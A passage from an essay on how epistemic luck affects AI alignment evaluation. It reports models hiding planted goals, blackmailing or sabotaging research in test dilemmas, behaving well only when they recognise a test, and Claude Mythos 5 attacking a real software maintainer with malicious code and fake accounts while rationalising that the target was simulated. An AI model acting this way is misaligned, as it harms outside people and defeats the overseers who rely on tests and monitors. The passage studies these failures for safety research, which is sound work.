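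The juice-box model gave good reasons for bad choices. Chacón Sartori studied the reverse in an experiment on speeding up programs, where 72% of Claude Opus 4.5's changes worked but only 41% of its explanations were correct. The model had ten rounds to improve each of ten programs. In each round it received measurements of how the processor was running, named a likely bottleneck, chose one of twelve changes and then received the result. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned moved in the predicted direction.

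The pattern reversed in a second task, where the model adjusted the training of a small image classifier and could see directly how large the errors were and how fast they were falling. 90% of its explanations were correct, but only 60% of its changes helped. In one round, the model correctly blamed unstable training on a switch of method, but after it applied its remedy, the classifier's error on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

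Chacón Sartori concludes that in both tasks the model did not act because of the reasons it gave (in epistemologists' terms, it lacked a basing relation). The scores cannot establish this, because they compare the explanation with what happened in the program, not with whatever led the model to choose the change.

Like the craftsman, the model could have chosen well for reasons that it explained badly. Chacón Sartori calls this "tacit expertise" in people, but he regards language models as the opposite, fluent in explanation but without the right connection between reasons and actions. To tell which description fits, someone would have to alter the program by removing the feature that made the recommended change useful. If the model still recommended that change, its earlier successes would look like intervening luck. If its recommendation changed, the faulty explanation would matter much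 less.

The 72% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly chosen change would have worked. In the main example, the largest speed-up was only about 1.3%. In a separate test of how many earlier rounds the model should see, its changes had an average success rate of 33% with five rounds and 20% with ten. Both rates are far below 72%, so that figure should not be treated as a general measure of the model's skill.

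Whether an explanation is correct is therefore only weak evidence about whether a success was lucky. The juice-box model shows this for correct explanations.

### Auditors looking for a planted goal

Researchers who cannot rely on a model's explanation of its behaviour have to find the basis for that behaviour in other ways. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team led by Samuel Marks tested whether this is possible by planting a proxy goal in a language model and asking others to find it. They trained the model to exploit systematic flaws in reward models, which stand in for human graders during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Like model B in the earlier example, it aimed at whatever its grader would accept.

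Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it. This shows that auditors can sometimes identify a proxy that a model conceals, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. The same people cannot repeat the exercise because they now know the goal.

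Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat the audit. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, often because it became fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools let the agents search the training data and inspect the model's internal workings. Both methods can reveal what a behaviour depends on without first producing a failure. Anthropic had also used the audited model while developing the agents, so the rates may be too high.

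AuditBench covers a wider range of cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any one was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, which used another model to write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue. Tools for inspecting a model's internals did worse than the best prompting methods. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, which concerned one model, but it suggests that the value of looking inside a model depends on the case.

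One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed it, because the auditor had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This clue to what the model had learned led the auditor to a distinguishing situation that it would probably not have tried by chance.

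The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The easiest models to audit had learned it from documents describing it and then received milder training against confessing. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded on these models 51% of the time, compared with 22% for models that had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing.

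At the lower rate, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. If half the audited models had a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour only from 50% to 44%. Nobody knows which of these models a model with a naturally acquired proxy goal would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

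### Training on reasons

Developers can also try to influence the basis of a model's behaviour directly, by training it on reasons as well as actions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often Claude models misbehaved in invented dilemmas, where a model could pursue a goal or avoid shutdown by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

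The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with extra instructions, such as to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but was more likely to discuss the ethics of what it was doing. In a third set of examples, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical problem, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The sizes are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

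| Training examples | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut each set to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples does not explain the gap between 15% and 3%. The topic of the advice examples does not explain their success either. The last step in making them was to have Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

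The advice examples are the best evidence that training on reasons extends the range of good behaviour, because they differed so much from the test. The model trained on them also misbehaved least on a broader automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Training on examples close to the test can make a model's good behaviour look broader than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

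It is less clear from these results why the model behaves this way. It may have learned to respond to ethical reasons, or it may have learned to act like a principled character, and such characters happen to refuse blackmail. Some other findings fit the second possibility. Fictional stories about admirable AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though they were not specifically about blackmail. In a larger experiment, combining such stories with documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

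In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then moved away from the character shaped by its safety training and fell back on expectations from pre-training, including those drawn from science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, part of its good behaviour depended on a name, much as Alice's answers depended on a label. The name was only part of the explanation, since misbehaviour was still fairly common when the AI was called Claude.

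Telling the two possibilities apart would require dilemmas that look alike but call for different actions. For example, revealing a manager's secret would be blackmail in one dilemma, but revealing it through the proper channel would prevent serious harm in another. A model that responded to the reasons would keep the secret in the first case and reveal it in the second, while a model that had learned to avoid anything resembling blackmail would keep it in both. The model's explanation of its choice could not replace this test, because the training rewarded stated reasons or included examples of them, and the juice-box model wrote sound reasons that had no effect on its choice. The dilemmas would also have to be convincing, because some models notice when they are being tested.

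## What tests of released models can show

When a model passes a test, its developers gain a reason to believe that it is aligned, meaning that it will act as they intend wherever they plan to use it. Their belief can be justified and true but still lucky, through either intervening or environmental luck. Pritchard's terms describe beliefs, so they fit this case more directly than they fit a model's behaviour. No published evaluation of a model appears to use them.

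### Luck in the developers' belief

Suppose scoring software that has worked for years develops a fault that makes it report a pass for every model. The developers, unaware of the fault, test a model, see a pass and conclude that the model is aligned. They are right, but the software would have reported a pass even if the model were misaligned. This is intervening luck, like that of the walker who reads a stopped clock at the right moment.

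Other developers, whose software works, pick one of twenty candidate models at random and test it. Nineteen of the candidates recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. The developers happen to pick the one that doesn't recognise it, so its score reflects how it would behave anyway. Nothing interferes with the test, but it would have given them a false belief about any of the other nineteen. Their luck is environmental, like Henry's when he happens to look at the one real barn among the façades.

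The developers' belief about a model can be lucky when the model's behaviour is not, and the reverse is also possible. If a model knows the subject of a quiz, but its developers expect it to do well only because of the faulty software, their belief is lucky but the model's right answers are not. The earlier model that always picked the longest option was lucky to answer correctly, but developers who knew its rule and had checked the finished quiz would have known that it would get full marks.

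### How often models recognise a test

With released models, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is a more likely problem than broken software. Bengio and colleagues report that models now tell tests from real use more often than they did at the start of 2025, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for tests of alignment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that these tests have to establish whether a model *will* misbehave when it gets the chance, which is harder than finding out what it can do.

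Measured rates vary widely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as resisting shutdown.

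Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, compared twelve models in one invented scenario. Each model worked as a research agent at an AI company, on an experiment it had objected to but the project lead had approved anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another 8. The other eleven models intervened covertly only once in a combined 220 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5, and no model from another company in more than 2.

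Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. If recognising a test had made it behave better, sabotage should have been rarer in the first group, but the runs are too few to establish a difference in either direction. Lynch and colleagues also warn against reading much into the other models' low rates. They developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a model that behaved well in the final version might have committed sabotage in one they never tried.

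There is more direct evidence that knowing about tests can change a model's behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports that Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) further trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures, and that the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A benchmark score may therefore overstate how safe a model is in ordinary use.

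Evaluators have become cautious about good results for this reason. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, although two Claude models often refused the research tasks. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, neither started sabotaging such research unprompted, and both refused less often than earlier models. The institute still could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised the tests. Mythos Preview also continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6.

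### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, UK AISI tested whether models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data, an exercise known as capture the flag. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 122 runs of the challenge across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June, did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

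In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, then used fake accounts to push for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer noticed the malicious content and that nobody approved the code. The model kept trying until it ran out of tokens. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) confirms that the attack caused no real-world harm.

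The model deserves no credit for that outcome, because an alert stranger and an unpersuaded maintainer stopped the attack. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a paper from November 2026, argues more generally that one cannot infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. The paper compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, people might reasonably have judged its action aligned with their intentions. Severe social harm decades later would not show they were wrong.

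The argument is only about consequences, so a model's conduct can still be used as evidence. Developers who decide in advance what they want can count a forbidden action as misalignment whether or not it hurts anyone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, already define misalignment this way.

Even so, developers' intentions can conflict. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions in some versions of the July challenge mistakenly put a network off limits that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. This broke an explicit instruction but followed the intended solution, so whether it was misalignment depends on which of the two counts as the designers' intention. Attacking an uninvolved person, by contrast, fitted neither the instructions nor the intended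 solution.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, at the time UK AISI first disclosed the incident, its researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. If the model made a reasonable mistake, the fault would lie more in its information than in its goals.

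In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for UK AISI by replaying the incident with better information. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a written summary and continues from it. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. Another model simulated the results of each action, so nothing reached the outside world.

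The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, and separately asked the model about the situation. With about four statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet the statements did not lower its attack rate, and it continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

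The replays work like the earlier ability test for models with proxies. The researchers changed whether a real person would suffer, which is part of what the intended goal is about, but the model's behaviour stayed the same. The model was able to stop, since an explicit prohibition usually did stop it. In an ordinary exercise the same conduct would have harmed nobody, but only because the designers had made sure every target was simulated.

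Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in replays where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Like the model that worked out the price of a juice box and then chose A, these models could describe a situation correctly and act against their description. Developers who relied on such answers to predict behaviour would have been wrong.

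When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave reasons that did not support the claim. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, although many human programmers keep one. Another was that the date was in 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all used to argue that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which training to complete tasks has favoured conclusions that let the model continue, but they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

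Such reasoning would often lead to a true conclusion, since the targets in these exercises are normally simulated. But the conclusion would be true by intervening luck, because the model would have reached it about a real person too. So when a model attacks a simulated target and explains that the target isn't real, evaluators cannot assume that it would spare a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating these attacks as important evidence of misalignment.

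A model can also have a good reason for the same mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one such case, involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model used invalid reasoning to justify it. A developer who took the absence of a flag as proof of good behaviour could therefore be right only by luck.

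### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated capture-the-flag scenarios to find out how common these attacks are. Each scenario gave a model an approved target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its reasoning to see why it held back in the other runs.

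| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
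| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differ widely here, although Anthropic had called the two models roughly comparable in the behavioural tests it reported when it released Mythos 5. Both findings may be correct, since Anthropic's comparison was not limited to this kind of attack. Opus 4.8 might also have attacked more if it had not run out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. But anyone who inferred from the earlier tests that the two would behave alike in these scenarios would have been wrong.

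Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outsider, which Opus 5.5 never did. When GPT-5.5 went no further, it mostly cited obstacles. If its stated reasons are accurate, its harmless record resembles an arranged success where the obstacles are secure, and intervening luck where they could easily have been missing. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that obstacles may partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to its successors, since a more capable model can overcome more of them.

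GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored low in these scenarios but frequently continued the attack in the replays. The rates are not directly comparable, because the replays started with an attack already under way and counted preparing an attack as well as delivering it. Still, these models routinely take over half-finished tasks during long work. Developers who had seen only the 100 scenarios could easily have missed the risk.

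Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less. Anthropic, which studied the incident along with UK AISI, suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. UK AISI does not rule that out, but the newer models also recognised the scenarios as alignment tests much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training. The same doubt applies to the replays, in which Opus 5.5 never attacked but more often reasoned that it might be in such a test.

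Estimates of how often a model recognises a test depend on how researchers measure it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning during the scenarios in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap means that the model may have doubted that a scenario was real even in runs where it voiced no suspicion.

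Järviniemi and colleagues also separate a model's suspicion that it is in an alignment test from its suspicion that its surroundings are simulated, because the two may have opposite effects. A model that expects someone to judge its conduct may be more careful than usual, while a model that thinks its target is fake may be less careful. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were made up, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

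### Good behaviour for the sake of the test

If the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test, their good behaviour was not an accident on their part. Unlike the coin agent, such a model responds to what its testers want, and it would act differently if they wanted something else. Evaluation simulators succeed with their graders in the same way, as does the rescuer who dives into the rapids only before an audience. The model's behaviour is still not sound, because it would stop once the model believed the situation was real.

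If the model then misbehaves in use, the developers' belief that it is aligned was false, so the question of luck does not arise. The model deceived them if it behaved well in order to give them that belief. But training may instead have made it cautious whenever a prompt looks like a test, much as Alice answered only questions with one label, in which case the developers are mistaken but not deceived. They could not tell which had happened from a difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in use.

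The developers' belief can also turn out true because the model never gets an opportunity to misbehave, or because it goes on suspecting a test in real use. In either case, the developers would be right for a reason that their test did not measure. This would be intervening luck for them, even though the model passed by skill. Such suspicion does occur in real use, but far too rarely to rely on as a safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic.

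Once developers know that models often recognise a test, they may no longer have much justification for trusting a model that passes it, even if they turn out to be right by luck. A pass, like an audit that finds nothing, is weaker evidence the larger the share of misaligned models that would also pass. Suppose half of all candidates are misaligned and the test exposes all of these except the ones that recognise it. A model that passes then has about a 9% chance of being misaligned if 10% of the misaligned models recognise the test, and about a 47% chance if 90% do. Someone who knew that recognition was common and trusted the model anyway would be closer to William, who guessed how his coin would land, than to Smith, who had good evidence.

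But a model that recognises a test may still behave well for other reasons, just as a rescuer may notice the crowd and still dive in for the dog's sake. Observing a model where it has less cause to suspect a test can help show whether its good behaviour depends on recognising one, and can reveal problems that a test missed for other reasons. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, the company spent 24 hours testing that model's alignment before letting staff use it as an agent. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, while Anthropic was monitoring its staff's use of the model.
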